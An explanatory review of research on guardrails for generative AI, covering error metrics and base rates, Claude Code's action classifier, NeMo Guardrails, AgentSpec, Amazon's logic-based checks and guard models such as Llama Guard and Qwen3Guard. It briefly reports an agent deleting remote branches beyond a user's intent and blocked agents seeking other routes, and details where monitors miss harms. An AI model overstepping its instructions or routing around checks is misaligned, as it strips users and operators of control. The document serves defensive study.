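# Scalable and transparent guardrail systems for generative AI: what the research has shown so far

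## What guardrails are and how they are measured

A guardrail is a check outside a generative AI model that screens the model's inputs, outputs or actions while the model is in use. The models are mostly large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude. A guardrail tests each item against a policy, a set of written rules on what to allow and what to stop, and returns a verdict such as safe or unsafe. Depending on the verdict, the surrounding software passes the item on, blocks it, sends it to a less capable model or reports it to a person.

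Researchers study whether a guardrail can serve many products and millions of users without costing too much, adding too much delay or making too many mistakes. They also study whether people outside the company that runs it can find out what it blocks and why.

### Where the check sits

Most developers also train the model itself to refuse harmful requests. This training changes the model's weights, the numbers that determine its behaviour, whereas a guardrail leaves them unchanged. *SoK* (Wang, Ji and colleagues, 2025), a survey of defences against jailbreaks (prompts written to get a model past its safeguards), defines guardrails by this difference. It counts a jailbreak as successful only if the guardrail lets the exchange through and the model produces harmful content. An attacker therefore has to get past both layers, though having two adds less protection if the same trick works on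 both.

Because a guardrail is separate from the model, an operator can put one around a model whose weights it does not have, and can change the guardrail without retraining the model. *AgentTrust* (2026), which presents a checker of this kind, treats guardrails and model training as complementary, since an external check can catch mistakes that a trained model still makes. Guardrail decisions are also easier to count than a model's own refusals, because a guardrail produces a verdict that the operator can log, while someone has to classify the model's text before counting it as a refusal.

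*Guardrailing large language models with TrustyAI Guardrails Orchestrator* (Misiura, Xu and Dahlem, 2025) follows one request through a system from the software company Red Hat. A user sends a message, and a routing program passes it to a detector for hateful and profane language. If the detector finds any, the user gets a warning and the model never receives the message. Otherwise the model writes an answer, the same detector checks it, and the user sees either the answer or a warning. A detector can be a trained classifier or something much simpler, like a pattern that matches credit card numbers.

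Checking the input avoids using compute to answer a request that will be blocked, which is a main motivation for the input filter in *NeuroFilter* (2026). An output check can examine the model's actual answer instead of predicting it, as an input check must, but only after the model has used compute to generate it.

Ordinary content filters work poorly for agents, which are models that act through tools by running commands, sending mail or editing files. *AgentTrust* points out that a general-purpose guard model's verdict on a command that wipes a disk depends on the surrounding text, not on whether the command can be undone. Developers therefore add a check on the agent's actions. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes one for the company's programming agent. Reading files and editing them inside the project need no check, but a classifier examines riskier steps, such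 as shell commands, before they run. The classifier receives the user's messages and the agent's proposed commands, but not the agent's own prose, so that a persuasive justification cannot sway the verdict. The check is meant to prevent incidents like one in which a user asked an agent to "clean up old branches" and the agent issued a command to delete branches on the remote server, which the user may not have intended.

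When several agents work in a chain, a guardrail's coverage depends on where the developer attaches it. OpenAI's *Guardrails and human review* documents a software kit in which input guardrails run only for the first agent and output guardrails run only for the agent that writes the final answer. A harmful action in the middle of the chain goes unchecked unless the developer has attached a guardrail to the tool that performs it.

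### From word lists to guard models

Automated moderation is much older than chatbots. *Policy-as-Prompt* (Palla, Redondo García and colleagues, 2025) begins its history with keyword filters and hash-matching, which compares digital fingerprints with those of known forbidden material. People evaded both by making small alterations. Then came classifiers that learned from examples labelled by human annotators. Google's subsidiary Jigsaw launched one of these, Perspective API, in 2017 to score comments for toxicity. At its peak it handled 500 million requests a day, according to *Bye Bye PERSPECTIVE API* (Hartmann, Tonneau and colleagues, 2026). Jigsaw's *Sunset Announcement and Transition Period* gives its last day as December 31, 2026. In August 2022, *New and improved content moderation tooling* (Markov, Zhang and colleagues, 2022) announced a classifier that OpenAI developers could use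 for free on text from OpenAI's models. It checks for sexual, hateful and violent content and the promotion of self-harm. Guard models followed, which are language models built to judge whether a prompt or response breaks a policy. *FlexGuard* (2026) counts Meta's Llama Guard series among the first at industry level. Many guard models have fixed categories and must be retrained to apply a new rule. *CoPE* (2025) contrasts these with more recent systems that read the policy as text each time they are used, so the operator can change the rules just by editing a document.

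### Counting the mistakes

A classifier usually produces a score, and someone has to choose the threshold at which an item is flagged. A lower threshold catches more harm but also flags more harmless material. *SITO* (Tuzhykov, 2026), a commissioned test of a commercial text-safety service called Tuteliq Detect, includes an example of how much this choice matters. On English messages about gambling harm, the service's risk score separated harmful from harmless messages perfectly, but its rule for recommending action missed 14.4% of the harmful ones.

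With the threshold fixed, the standard measures are all ratios of simple counts:

- False positive rate: of the harmless items, the share that the guardrail wrongly flags.
- False negative rate: of the harmful items, the share that it misses.
- Recall: of the harmful items, the share that it catches, which is one minus the false negative rate.
- Precision: of the items it flags, the share that really are harmful.
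- F1 score: the harmonic mean of precision and recall, 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall), which stays close to the lower of the two.
- Flag rate: of all real traffic, the share that it flags, rightly or wrongly.

The flag rate is the share of items a guardrail flags. An operator can measure it on live traffic without labeling items as harmful or harmless, which every other measure requires. Anthropic has published live-traffic flag rates for its Constitutional Classifiers. If harm is rare, the flag rate is close to the false positive rate, because nearly all traffic is harmless. The flag rate gives no information about the harmful items the guardrail missed.

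That rarity causes most of the trouble in reading guardrail results. Suppose that a service receives 1,000,000 requests, of which 10 are harmful, and that its guardrail catches 95% of the harmful ones and wrongly flags 0.05% of the rest. On average the counts come out like this:

| | Flagged | Let through | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful | 9.5 | 0.5 | 10 |
| Harmless | about 500 | about 999,490 | 999,990 |
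| Total | about 510 | about 999,490 | 1,000,000 |

About 500 of the roughly 510 flags are mistakes, so precision is under 2%. Better recall would hardly help, since a guardrail that caught all ten would still raise the same 500 false flags. For half of the flags to be right, the false positive rate would have to fall to about one in 100,000. Accuracy, the share of verdicts that are correct, is useless here because a program that approves everything would score 99.999%, higher than this guardrail's 99.95%.

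In general, if p is the share of traffic that is harmful,

precision = (p × recall) / (p × recall + (1 − p) × false positive rate).

The argument comes from computer security. Axelsson (1999), in *The Base-Rate Fallacy and its Implications for the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection*, imagined a small computer installation that logs a million records a day, 20 of them left by intruders. Even with perfect detection and one false alarm per 100,000 records, only two thirds of the alarms would be real. With a more realistic detection rate of 70%, the share falls to about 58%. Axelsson concluded that the false alarm rate limits such a system far more than its detection rate does.

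Test sets hide this because their makers include a large share of harmful examples. On a test set that is half harmful, the guardrail in the example would have a precision of 99.9% and an F1 score of 0.97, but on the million requests its F1 score is 0.04. Google sensibly advises developers to prefer F1 to accuracy when one class is rare, but F1 also depends on the share of harmful examples, so F1 scores from test sets with different mixes are not comparable.

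*What Standard Evaluations Hide About Detectors of Hijacked LLM Agents* (Abbasi, Núñez V. and Shahraki, 2026) shows how common the problem is. The researchers audited eleven evaluations of detectors that look for agents under an attacker's control. Attacks or anomalies made up 16% to 86% of the test samples, and no evaluation varied that share. They then recalculated the results assuming that 2% of sessions are attacks. A detector with an AUROC of 0.879 (a measure of ranking that ignores the threshold, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect) had a precision of 0.076, or about twelve false alerts for every true one. Changing only how many of the harmless sessions looked suspicious moved the precision between 0.039 and 0.117. The detector was a simple statistical model that the researchers had trained themselves, so the figure should not be carried over to commercial products, although the formula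 used to calculate it applies to them too.

Scores can be misleading in the same way. Hartmann and colleagues report that Jigsaw normalised Perspective's scores against a data set that was half toxic. If a score of 0.9 meant a 90% chance of toxicity in such a data set, it would mean only about an 8% chance on a forum where one comment in a hundred is toxic.

Whether low precision matters depends on what the operator does with a flag. OpenAI suggests filtering the content, sending it to a reviewer or intervening with the account. Wrongly blocking 500 requests in a million is a small nuisance spread over many people, but suspending 500 innocent users is much more serious. Sending the flags to human reviewers uses up their attention, and Axelsson expected a security officer who sees mostly false alarms to learn to ignore all alarms.

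There is some evidence of a related fatigue among users who are asked to approve an AI's actions. Claude Code used to ask its users to approve each risky step, and they approved 97% of these requests, according to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026). Anthropic also had 1,053 paid testers work through a coding session in which one request was for a clearly dangerous command. Only 13.6% refused it, and the share fell from about 17% early in a session to about 5% after 50 or more requests. The automated check blocked 89% of the same commands. Anthropic was making the case for its own product, and the testers may have been careless because their own code wasn't at stake, but it is hard to explain the decline within sessions that way.

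### What "scalable" can mean

In the plainest sense, a guardrail is scalable if it adds little cost per request. A guard model is itself a language model, so running it on every prompt and answer adds to the cost of running the model it guards. A cheaper option is a probe, a small classifier that reads the guarded model's internal activations, the intermediate numbers it computes while producing an answer. The model has to compute these anyway, so the probe adds very little cost, and *Legilimens* (2024) argues for reusing them for this reason. However, a probe needs access to the activations, which customers who pay to use a model over the internet don't normally have.

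Another way to save money is a cascade, in which a cheap check screens everything and passes only the doubtful cases to a more expensive one. Usually, only flagged items are passed on, so the expensive check can correct false alarms but cannot catch harmful content that the cheap check missed.

Anthropic reports both error rates for a two-stage guardrail in Claude Code. The first stage gives a one-word verdict, and the second reasons about the action only if that verdict is to block. On 10,000 real actions from Anthropic employees' sessions, the second stage cut the false positive rate from 8.5% to 0.4%. On 52 real cases in which the agent had overstepped, it raised the false negative rate from 6.6% to 17%. Because there were so few cases, the true rate behind the 17% figure could plausibly be anywhere from about 9% to 30%.

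Guardrails can also delay responses, and reducing that delay sometimes raises the cost. Wang and colleagues define the delay as the average response time with the guardrail minus the average without it. A developer can make the model wait for the input check or run the two at the same time. Running them in parallel is faster for the user, as OpenAI notes in its documentation, but the developer pays for answers that the guardrail then discards, and an agent may act before the check finishes.

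Guardrails can also fail to scale to many policies, even when they are fast and need little compute. A bank and a games company want different rules, and they may want to enforce the rules they share with different strictness. *FlexGuard* argues that most guard models adapt poorly to differences in strictness because they return only a yes or no.

The last sense is range across languages and industries. Error rates in one setting poorly predict those in another, and missed harmful messages and false alarms need not rise or fall together. In Tuzhykov's test, the service caught 88.6% of harmful messages in English and 92.6% in Ukrainian. It wrongly flagged 1.3% of harmless messages in English and 4.3% in Ukrainian, although the uncertainty ranges overlap. Language models wrote all the test messages, and the share of harmful messages the service caught fell to 67.9% on a small English set from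 a model family that had no other role in the test. The better figures may therefore overstate how well the service works.

### What "transparent" can mean

"Transparent" is at least as loose a word. It can mean that the rules are published, so people know what the guardrail is supposed to stop, or that the guardrail gives readable reasons for a particular verdict. It can mean that the weights are open, so anyone can download and run the guard model. For someone whose request was blocked, it may just mean being told so. Researchers often mean that outside testers have access and can measure the error rates themselves.

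A company can provide one of these and withhold the rest. For example, a guard model with open weights may output only a category and a score. Anyone can run it on a million examples and chart its errors, but neither the output nor the weights contain a readable reason why it blocked a particular harmless question. A closed model may instead return a fluent paragraph of reasons while applying rules that nobody outside the company has read.

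Perspective is the best-documented case of a system that was transparent in some senses but not others. Jigsaw published a definition of toxicity, documentation and advice on thresholds, and gave researchers free access. Hartmann and colleagues acknowledge that this was unusually open for a commercial service. But the published definition covered comments that were rude, disrespectful or unreasonable and also likely to drive people out of a discussion, while the instructions to annotators required only one of these conditions, so the classifier learned a slightly different rule from the published one. Jigsaw also retrained the model without a public record of versions. When Pozzobon and colleagues rescored a standard collection of prompts in 2023, about 10,000 had gone from toxic to non-toxic and 232 the other way, a net fall of 49% in the number labelled toxic. Outsiders could measure such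 shifts, as well as biases against particular groups, but they could not trace the biases to a cause without the training data and details of the annotators.

Guardrails differ in whether and how they notify the person affected. Red Hat's system sends the user a warning. Claude Code returns the refusal and its reason to the agent, which usually looks for another approach. A person has to step in only if the agent prompts them, or after three blocks in a row or twenty in a session.

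Outside testers also differ in how much access they have. Anthropic let Apollo Research, a British AI safety company, attack the Claude Code check with synthetic cases, and reports that the miss rate on them fell from 12% to 7% after it acted on the results. The public has to rely on Anthropic's own account of this test. Uninvited testers can use only what an ordinary customer can see. *Longitudinal Monitoring of LLM Content Moderation of Social Issues* (2025) describes AI Watchman, a system that submits texts on social issues to several chat models and to OpenAI's moderation endpoint over time to detect changes that the companies never announced. Refusal rates ranged from 1.2% to 3.9% across the models. Testers can use an audit like this to establish that behaviour changed, but they have to infer which rule or layer was responsible.

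Companies also have a reason to withhold some of this information. Wang and colleagues warn that explanations of a guardrail's decisions may give attackers something new to exploit, and a detailed rulebook helps them look for gaps. This is a better reason to avoid publishing every rule and reason than to avoid telling people that a guardrail blocked them, since most attackers can work out that they were blocked.

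## Rules written as code

Guardrail rules written as code are the easiest to publish and inspect. A coded rule always returns the same verdict for the same input, and a reader can find the line that produced it. Red Hat's *Chapter 1. Enabling AI safety with NeMo Guardrails*, a guide to an open-source toolkit from NVIDIA, includes a rule that blocks any message containing the words "password", "secret", "token" or "api_key". The rule is meant to stop people from pasting in credentials. It would also block someone who asks how to reset a password, but anyone who reads the rule can see that in advance and change it.

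That rule checks the characters of a message. Most policies are about what a message means or what an action would do, and code can test these only after something has turned them into values it can compare. Sometimes a person does this in advance by writing a list, but more often a language model does it, which makes an exact rule depend on a statistical step. Three systems with readable rules show how much that step matters.

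### NeMo Guardrails

NVIDIA's toolkit runs between the user and the model. *NeMo Guardrails* (Rebedea, Dinu and colleagues, 2023) describes the toolkit's rule language, Colang, as a mix of English and Python. A developer names a kind of message, lists a few samples of it, and writes a "flow" that sets what happens next. A guide from the database company Pinecone, also titled *NeMo Guardrails*, gives the example of a shopping assistant. The developer defines "ask politics" with samples such as "thoughts on the president?" and writes a fixed reply in which the assistant declines to talk about politics. A three-line flow connects the two and has the assistant offer help with something else.

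Users rarely type one of the samples word for word, so the toolkit handles each message in three steps:

1. It finds the samples most similar to the message (five of them in the published prompt) and shows them to a language model, which writes a short label for the message, such as "ask politics". Rebedea and colleagues call this label a canonical form.
2. If the label matches a flow, the flow determines the next step. If no flow matches, the model makes up a next step, using similar flows as a guide.
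3. The model writes the reply, unless the developer has supplied a fixed one.

Only the second step applies a rule as written, and it applies the right rule only if the model chose the right label. The model can invent labels the developer never defined. In a test on 231 banking messages of 77 kinds, some models, including gpt-3.5-turbo, varied their labels. Rebedea and colleagues therefore recommend accepting a similar label in place of an identical one. Good performance required at least three samples for each kind of message. *Building Guardrails for Large Language Models* (2024) likewise links the toolkit's effectiveness to the search that picks the samples.

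Someone reading the Colang file also cannot tell what the system will do when no flow matches a request. Rebedea and colleagues give the example of a travel service with a flow for booking bus tickets. If a user wants a flight instead, the model should generate a similar flow by itself, but that flow does not appear in the file.

The toolkit's best safety figures in 2023 came from two extra checks, one on the input and one on the output, rather than from dialogue flows. Each check asks a language model a yes-or-no question. With both in place, gpt-3.5-turbo blocked close to 99% of harmful requests, compared with 93% without them, but it also blocked 2% of helpful ones. Dialogue flows roughly tripled the cost and the delay because their three steps need three model calls in sequence.

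NVIDIA has since made many changes. According to NVIDIA's *Guardrails Process*, a developer can combine the three steps in a single model call, or skip the model in the first step and use the label of the closest sample. That match is still statistical, because an embedding model, which turns sentences into lists of numbers, determines which sample is closest.

The larger change is that the toolkit no longer depends on Colang. Version 0.21.0 introduced a second engine, IORails, which runs input and output checks in parallel, according to NVIDIA's *Release Notes*. Developers who want custom dialogue flows still need the older engine, according to NVIDIA's *Engine Feature Support*. NVIDIA's *Rail Engine Support* lists 36 built-in checks with 86 entry points, 67 of which IORails can run without Colang. Several of the checks call a guard model such as Llama Guard. According to Red Hat's guide,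 developers who use only built-in checks can leave the Colang file empty. Colang 2.0 was expected to leave beta and become the default in version 0.11.0, according to a release note reposted as NewReleases' *github NVIDIA-NeMo/Guardrails v0.9.0*. The toolkit has since reached 0.24.1, and NVIDIA's *Colang 2.0 Guide* still describes Colang 2.0 as a beta.

In many current configurations, then, the readable part mostly specifies which checks run, in what order, and what happens when one fails. These details can still matter a lot. According to NVIDIA's *Configuration YAML Schema Reference*, if a developer turns on streaming for output checks, the system by default sends text to the user before the checks have examined it. NVIDIA's *Release Notes* for version 0.24.0 list a fix for a fault that had counted unreadable replies from a content-safety model as passed checks.

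### AgentSpec

Rules are easier to apply to agents, because an agent's action is already structured. It consists of a named tool and its inputs, so a rule can often test it without a model having to interpret a sentence. Wang, Poskitt and Sun (2025), in *AgentSpec*, built a rule language on this. Each rule has a trigger (the event that activates it), one or more conditions, and an enforcement action. One of their rules for a robot that does household tasks reads:

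```
rule @stop_pouring_damage
trigger pour
check !is_into_wettable_object
enforce stop
end
```

Suppose someone tells the robot to fill a mug with water and pour it onto a laptop. The agent plans five steps: find the mug, fill it, pick it up, find the laptop, pour. The first four do not trigger the rule. Before the fifth, AgentSpec runs the condition, a small Python function that checks whether the target is on a list of things that are allowed to get wet. The list includes houseplants but not laptops. The exclamation mark means "not", so the condition is true for the laptop and AgentSpec stops the agent. For a houseplant, the condition would be false and the agent would pour.

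The rule is exact, but much of its content is in the list, which does not appear in these five lines. The rule also relies on whoever wrote the list to anticipate every case, so an empty bucket would count as unsafe if nobody had thought to include it.

A rule can also require the user's confirmation, trigger a preset action, or make the agent's model reconsider. In the paper's banking example, the agent must get the user's confirmation before it sends money to anyone who isn't a verified family member. This protects a parent who regularly pays a son named Bob if the agent picks a different Bob.

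Wang, Poskitt and Sun tested AgentSpec on a programming agent, a robot agent and the Apollo self-driving system. They wrote the first set of rules by hand, then had OpenAI's o1 model write rules for the same three domains.

| Domain | Test cases | Hand-written rules | Result with hand-written rules | Result with o1's rules |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Programming | 750 risky instructions | 25 | Over 90% of unsafe runs intercepted | 87.26% intercepted |
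| Robot | 250 risky tasks | 12 | No hazardous task completed | 95.56% intercepted |
| Driving | 8 law-breaking scenarios | 6 | 8 prevented | 5 prevented |

In the programming test, the agent tried to run a program in 422 of the 750 cases, and the rules flagged 333 of those programs, or 79%. The share rises to 91% if two categories are excluded because the agent's programs turned out not to contain the requested bug. The researchers then inspected the flagged programs and let 58 of the 333 through as harmless, including every one flagged for loading stored data unsafely. All the instructions were risky, so the test didn't measure how often the rules would interrupt ordinary programming.

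In the robot test, the agent completed 58.62% of safe tasks without AgentSpec and 54.26% with it, a modest loss. In the ten hazardous categories, it completed between 0% and 79% of tasks without the rules, depending on the category. For o1's rules, the paper reports 95.56% as both the precision and the share of risky cases stopped, but it also reports a recall of 70.96%. Recall is the share of risky cases stopped, so one of these descriptions must be wrong, and the 95.56% in the table may overstate how much o1's rules caught.

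The hand-written rules are good evidence that the language can express the right restrictions. They are weaker evidence of how well such rules would handle new hazards, because the researchers wrote them from the risk descriptions that came with the test sets. The pouring rule alone accounted for 96 of the 250 robot cases.

Checking the rules' conditions adds almost no delay. It took an average of 2.83 milliseconds for the programming agent, whose whole runs took 25.4 seconds, and 1.11 milliseconds for the robot, whose runs took 9.82 seconds. Rules that require asking a user or a model take longer.

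Later work found predictable gaps. *Beyond Suspicious Steps* (2026) used AgentSpec as a baseline with three rules, covering file deletion, sending data out and access to system files. It studied semantic failures, such as an agent drifting from its role or rewriting its goal, which can happen without any of those operations. In *Representation Transitions Reveal Emerging Safety Risks in Multi-Turn LLM Agents* (2026), Wang, Zhang and colleagues, including all three creators of AgentSpec, tested attacks that split a harmful task into several requests. They report that checking actions one at a time fails here because each step is permissible by itself.

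This limit comes partly from the rules people write rather than from the language. An AgentSpec condition can examine the whole run so far, so a developer could write a rule against reading a customer file and then sending an email. *Formal Runtime Verification for Tool-Using LLM Agents* (2026) acknowledges that rule engines can handle such histories with enough custom code, but proposes using languages designed for sequences of events. With either approach, someone has to anticipate the dangerous combination in order to write a rule against it.

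### Amazon's automated reasoning checks

Amazon's system addresses a different problem, which is whether a chatbot's answer about a policy is correct. An airline might use it to check what its chatbot tells customers about refunds. *A Neurosymbolic Approach to Natural Language Formalization and Verification* (Bayless, Buliani and colleagues, 2025) describes the method, but the details and figures here come from a later version by An, Bayless and colleagues, who call the system Automated Reasoning checks. Amazon sells it as part of its Bedrock Guardrails service.

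The system first uses language models to translate the policy document into logical rules, once per policy, and the customer's experts can inspect and correct these rules. Then, for each question and answer, language models translate the text into premises (the facts of the case) and a conclusion (the answer's claim). A solver, a program that works out what follows from a set of logical statements, compares these with the policy. It returns "valid" if the conclusion must be true, "invalid" if it must be false, "satisfiable" if it could be either, and "impossible" if the premises themselves contradict the policy.

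An and colleagues illustrate this with a park's admission policy. A ticket costs $50, or 75% of that in the low season. Seniors get 40% off but pay a $10 processing fee. Visitors can pay up to half of the admission fee with credits, which cost $0.60 per dollar of credit and come in blocks of five. Using credits caps the discount at 25%. A 10% tax applies to what the visitor finally spends. A senior with $35.40 asks about visiting in the low season, and the chatbot answers that $35.40 isn't enough.

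Without credits, the chatbot is right:

(37.50 × 0.60 + 10) × 1.10 = $35.75.

With credits, the smaller discount raises the fee to 37.50 × 0.75 + 10 = $38.125. But the visitor can cover $15 of it with credits that cost $9, and pay the remaining $23.125 in cash:

(9 + 23.125) × 1.10 = $35.34.

That is six cents under budget. The solver returned "satisfiable" and produced both cases. Two Claude models from 2025 labeled the chatbot's answer valid, based on the assumption that a smaller discount must make credits a bad deal.

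To reduce translation errors, the system has three language models translate each question and answer, then uses the solver to check whether the translations mean the same thing. By default, all three must agree. Otherwise, the system reports that the text is ambiguous and gives no verdict on the answer.

An and colleagues tested the system on 563 questions and answers, three times each, for 1,689 decisions. They measured soundness, which they define as the share of all decisions that are not false approvals. The system made ten false approvals, so its soundness was 99.4%. In 1,131 of the decisions the answer was correct, but the system approved only 169 of these, a recall of 14.9%. It wrongly rejected the other 85% or left them undecided, and the scoring does not separate the two.

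These figures have to be read together, because a checker that never approved anything would have a soundness of 100%. The comparison with other methods is more informative. It includes a language model that judges answers directly; SelfCheckGPT, which compares several sampled responses; and LINC, an earlier system that also combines a language model with a logic program.

| Method | False approvals (of 558) | Correct answers approved (of 1,131) | Soundness | Share of approvals that were false |
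|---|---|---|---|---|
| Amazon, three translations must agree | 10 | 169 | 99.4% | 5.6% |
| Amazon, one translation | 27 | 317 | 98.4% | 7.8% |
| Language model judge, three votes must agree | 30 | 366 | 98.2% | 7.6% |
| Language model judge, one vote | 35 | 400 | 97.9% | 8.0% |
| SelfCheckGPT | 118 | 976 | 93.0% | 10.8% |
| LINC | 1 | 75 | 99.9% | 1.3% |

With a single translation, Amazon's system was about as accurate as a language model that used no logic, and about 8% of each one's approvals were false. Requiring three translations to agree lowered Amazon's rate to 5.6%, but the counts are so small that the difference could be due to chance. Most of the gain in soundness came from approving fewer answers. LINC did better on false approvals, but it failed to produce a usable translation in 696 of the 1,689 decisions, compared with five for Amazon's system.

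Amazon defends the low recall on the grounds that the chatbot can revise an unapproved answer using the solver's feedback, or pass the customer to a person. On policies from six businesses, which people had helped to correct, three rounds of revision raised the share of valid answers from 9% to 46%. The same system judged the revisions, so this is not independent evidence that they were right. The original test set provides better evidence. Human annotators had marked 14 of its questions as unanswerable from the source text. After up to ten rounds of revision, Amazon's system approved an answer to one of them, while the other methods approved answers to between 9 and 14.

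Almost everyone on the research team works for Amazon Web Services, and the version of the test set they used is not public. They created many of the wrong answers mechanically, for instance by removing a condition from a correct answer. They acknowledge that real chatbot errors may look different. The system takes 5 to 15 seconds per answer on average, which is slow for a live chat and thousands of times slower than checking AgentSpec's conditions.

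### The translation problem

A solver can work correctly and still return the wrong verdict, because it uses only the translated policy. The park's policy defines a senior as someone over 65. If the model translating the policy writes "65 or over" instead, the chatbot will wrongly tell a visitor who is exactly 65 that the senior discount applies.

| | Faithful translation | Mistranslation |
|---|---|---|
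| Rule | Discount if and only if age > 65 | Discount if and only if age ≥ 65 |
| Premise | Age = 65 | Age = 65 |
| Conclusion to check | Discount applies | Discount applies |
| Solver's verdict | Invalid | Valid |

The solver's reasoning is sound in both columns. Having three models translate the answer wouldn't help here, because all three would use the same faulty policy rule. They would all agree, and the system would report full confidence in a false approval.

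An and colleagues ran into a similar error with the refund policy of the airline Ryanair. The policy begins with a rule that passengers who didn't travel on a flight that operated get no refund, and lists exceptions later. The translation included both the general rule and an exception for passengers the airline had refused to board, but did not connect them. When the chatbot correctly told such a passenger that a refund was due, the solver returned "impossible" and identified the two conflicting rules. It found the conflict only because the translation included the exception. Without the exception, the solver would have marked the correct answer invalid.

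Correcting the Ryanair rules by hand took several hours. On a test of 62 items, false approvals fell from two to none and recall rose from 25% to 45.5%. Only 18 of the items were wrong answers, so the result is still compatible with a true rate of false approvals of up to about 15%. Some of the difficulties came from ambiguity in the policy itself. For example, it says that passengers "may be entitled" to a refund after a delay of five hours, but doesn't make clear whether this applies to those who flew anyway. Someone at the airline has to decide this before the rule can be translated faithfully.

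The rules that o1 wrote for AgentSpec went wrong in similar ways. Given a vague instruction not to pour liquids where this would be unsafe, o1 banned all pouring, so the robot could no longer water a plant. Its rule against deleting critical configuration files covered only the files mentioned in its examples. For a law on driving in fog or rain, it limited the car's speed only in the fast lane. AgentSpec enforced each of these rules exactly as written. Models newer than o1 would probably make fewer such mistakes, but the enforcement step still could not detect them.

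One remedy is to test the translation. In *Faithful Autoformalization via Roundtrip Verification and Repair*, Amrollahi, Lopez and Barrett have a model translate a statement into logic, back into English and into logic again, and use a formal tool to check that the two logical versions are equivalent. They tried this on Texas transport and parks law. If the versions aren't equivalent, something went wrong, and the mismatch helps locate the error. Equivalence is weaker evidence that the translation is correct, since a model that misread "over 65" as "65 or over" in the first step could preserve that mistake in the next two.

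The other remedy is for people to read the rules, and being able to do this is the main advantage of having them in code. Amazon's system displays them in structured English for customers who don't know the logic language. But there can be a lot to read. A 274-page document produced 1,467 rules and 1,968 variables. People also misread formal rules. Vatsa, Hall and Eiers (2025), in *Neurosymbolic Characterization for Reliable Access Control Policy Analysis*, studied how people review changes to the rules that determine who can access what in a cloud system. On the hardest part of the review, they were 39% accurate. This rose to 93% when they had a tool that summarised which requests a policy allows.

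*LEANGUARD* (2026) uses Lean, a language for computer-checked proofs, to guarantee that an agent's tool calls comply with a policy. The guarantee applies only to the formal version of the policy and to inputs that the operator trusts. Formal proof is most useful when little needs translating, as with a payment whose amount and recipient are already separate fields. With free text, a model must do the translation, and the guardrail can be no more reliable than that model.

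An operator could have a model read the policy in ordinary language for every check instead of translating it into code, but then there would be no single line to correct when a verdict is wrong. In the park example, where the rule is written as code, changing "≥" to ">" fixes it for every later visitor.

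## Open guard models with fixed categories

To build a guard model, a developer describes each kind of harm in ordinary language and trains a language model on thousands of labelled examples, from which it learns to distinguish harmful text from harmless text. Unlike coded rules, the model can judge wording that its developer did not anticipate. But nobody can read the rule it has learned, because the rule exists only as millions or billions of weights.

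Meta, Google, NVIDIA, IBM and Alibaba have all published the weights of guard models, so outsiders have been able to test them at length. The results often conflict. In one test of 14 models, Alibaba's came first or tenth depending on how the researchers counted one of its three labels.

### Llama Guard

Inan, Upasani and colleagues (2023), in *Llama Guard*, described a design that many later models follow. The team, at Meta, took the smallest Llama 2 model, with 7 billion weights, and trained it to recognise six categories of harm: violence and hate, sexual content, illegal weapons, controlled substances, self-harm, and criminal planning. A check works like this:

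1. The surrounding software fills in a template. It holds an instruction to check either the user's messages or the assistant's, the numbered categories with a description of each, the conversation, and the required output format.
2. The model processes the template and computes a probability for every token (a word or piece of a word) that could come next. Training has taught it to start with "safe" or "unsafe", each of which is a single token.
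3. If the verdict is "unsafe", the model adds a line with the codes of the violated categories, such as O3 for criminal planning.

In the paper's example, a user asks how to buy a tiger in America, and the assistant suggests stealing one from a zoo. The check on the user's message returns "safe", while the check on the assistant's reply returns "unsafe" and the category O3. Both checks use the same weights and differ only in the wording of the template.

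The first token also provides a score. The model gives each possible next token w a number z(w), and the probability of "unsafe" is

P(unsafe) = exp(z(unsafe)) / Σ exp(z(w)),

where the sum covers the whole vocabulary. Suppose a message gets 0.30 for "unsafe" and 0.69 for "safe". The model's own answer would be "safe", but an operator who sets the threshold at 0.2 would flag the message anyway. To get a score for one category, the operator leaves only that category in the template, so six separate scores take six runs.

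The training set was small. Inan and colleagues took opening prompts from an Anthropic data set, had a Llama model write replies, and asked Meta's in-house red team to label both. This produced 13,997 pairs, three quarters of them for training. The categories were uneven, with 3,915 prompts about criminal planning and 89 about self-harm. In some examples, Inan and colleagues also deleted the violated category from the template and changed the correct answer to "safe", to teach the model to apply only the categories listed.

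The team measured performance by AUPRC, the area under the precision-recall curve, which summarises precision across all thresholds (1 is perfect).

| Prompts from | Llama Guard | OpenAI's moderation service | Perspective |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama Guard's own test set | 0.945 | 0.764 | 0.728 |
| OpenAI's moderation test set | 0.847 | 0.856 | 0.787 |
| ToxicChat (real user prompts) | 0.626 | 0.588 | 0.532 |

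The first row favors Llama Guard because the test set follows Llama Guard's own categories. ToxicChat is the fairest of the three comparisons, since none of the systems had trained on it, and Llama Guard's lead there is modest. A good AUPRC also doesn't show whether the default threshold is well chosen, which mattered in later tests.

Llama Guard's categories are only partly fixed. An operator can edit the list in the template, but the model's judgments of harm still depend mostly on its training. On OpenAI's test set, swapping in OpenAI's categories raised the score only from 0.837 to 0.847, and adding a few examples for each category raised it to 0.872. Further training adapts the model more effectively. With only a fifth of ToxicChat's training data, Llama Guard matched an ordinary Llama 2 model trained on all of it.

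### A label for disputed cases

The *Qwen3Guard Technical Report* (2025), from Alibaba's Qwen team, adds a third label, "controversial", to "safe" and "unsafe". It covers content whose harmfulness depends on the context or on the policy in force. Operators can choose a strict mode, which treats controversial content as unsafe, or a loose mode, which treats it as safe.

People did not pick out the controversial examples. The Qwen team had noticed that the mix of training data changes how strict a model becomes: with twice as many safe examples, a model let more borderline items through. The team used this to find the borderline items automatically:

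1. Split the training data into halves A and B.
2. Train two kinds of model on half A, one with extra safe examples and one with extra unsafe ones, so that one is looser than the other.
3. Run both on half B, and label an item controversial where they disagree.
4. Swap the halves and repeat.

The size of the "controversial" class therefore depends on how far the team skewed the two mixes, and the team had no written rule for checking those labels. Most of the other labels are also partly machine-made. The full set has 1.19 million examples, and Qwen models voted on the ones that people had not labelled. Their votes matched human labels with an F1 above 0.9 on a validation set.

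The choice of mode has a large effect. These are F1 scores, out of 100, for the version with 8 billion weights on English prompts:

| Test set | Strict | Loose |
|---|---|---|
| Aegis | 91.4 | 76.0 |
| OpenAI Moderation | 68.8 | 81.3 |
| ToxicChat | 68.9 | 82.8 |
| Average of all seven test sets | 86.2 | 86.3 |

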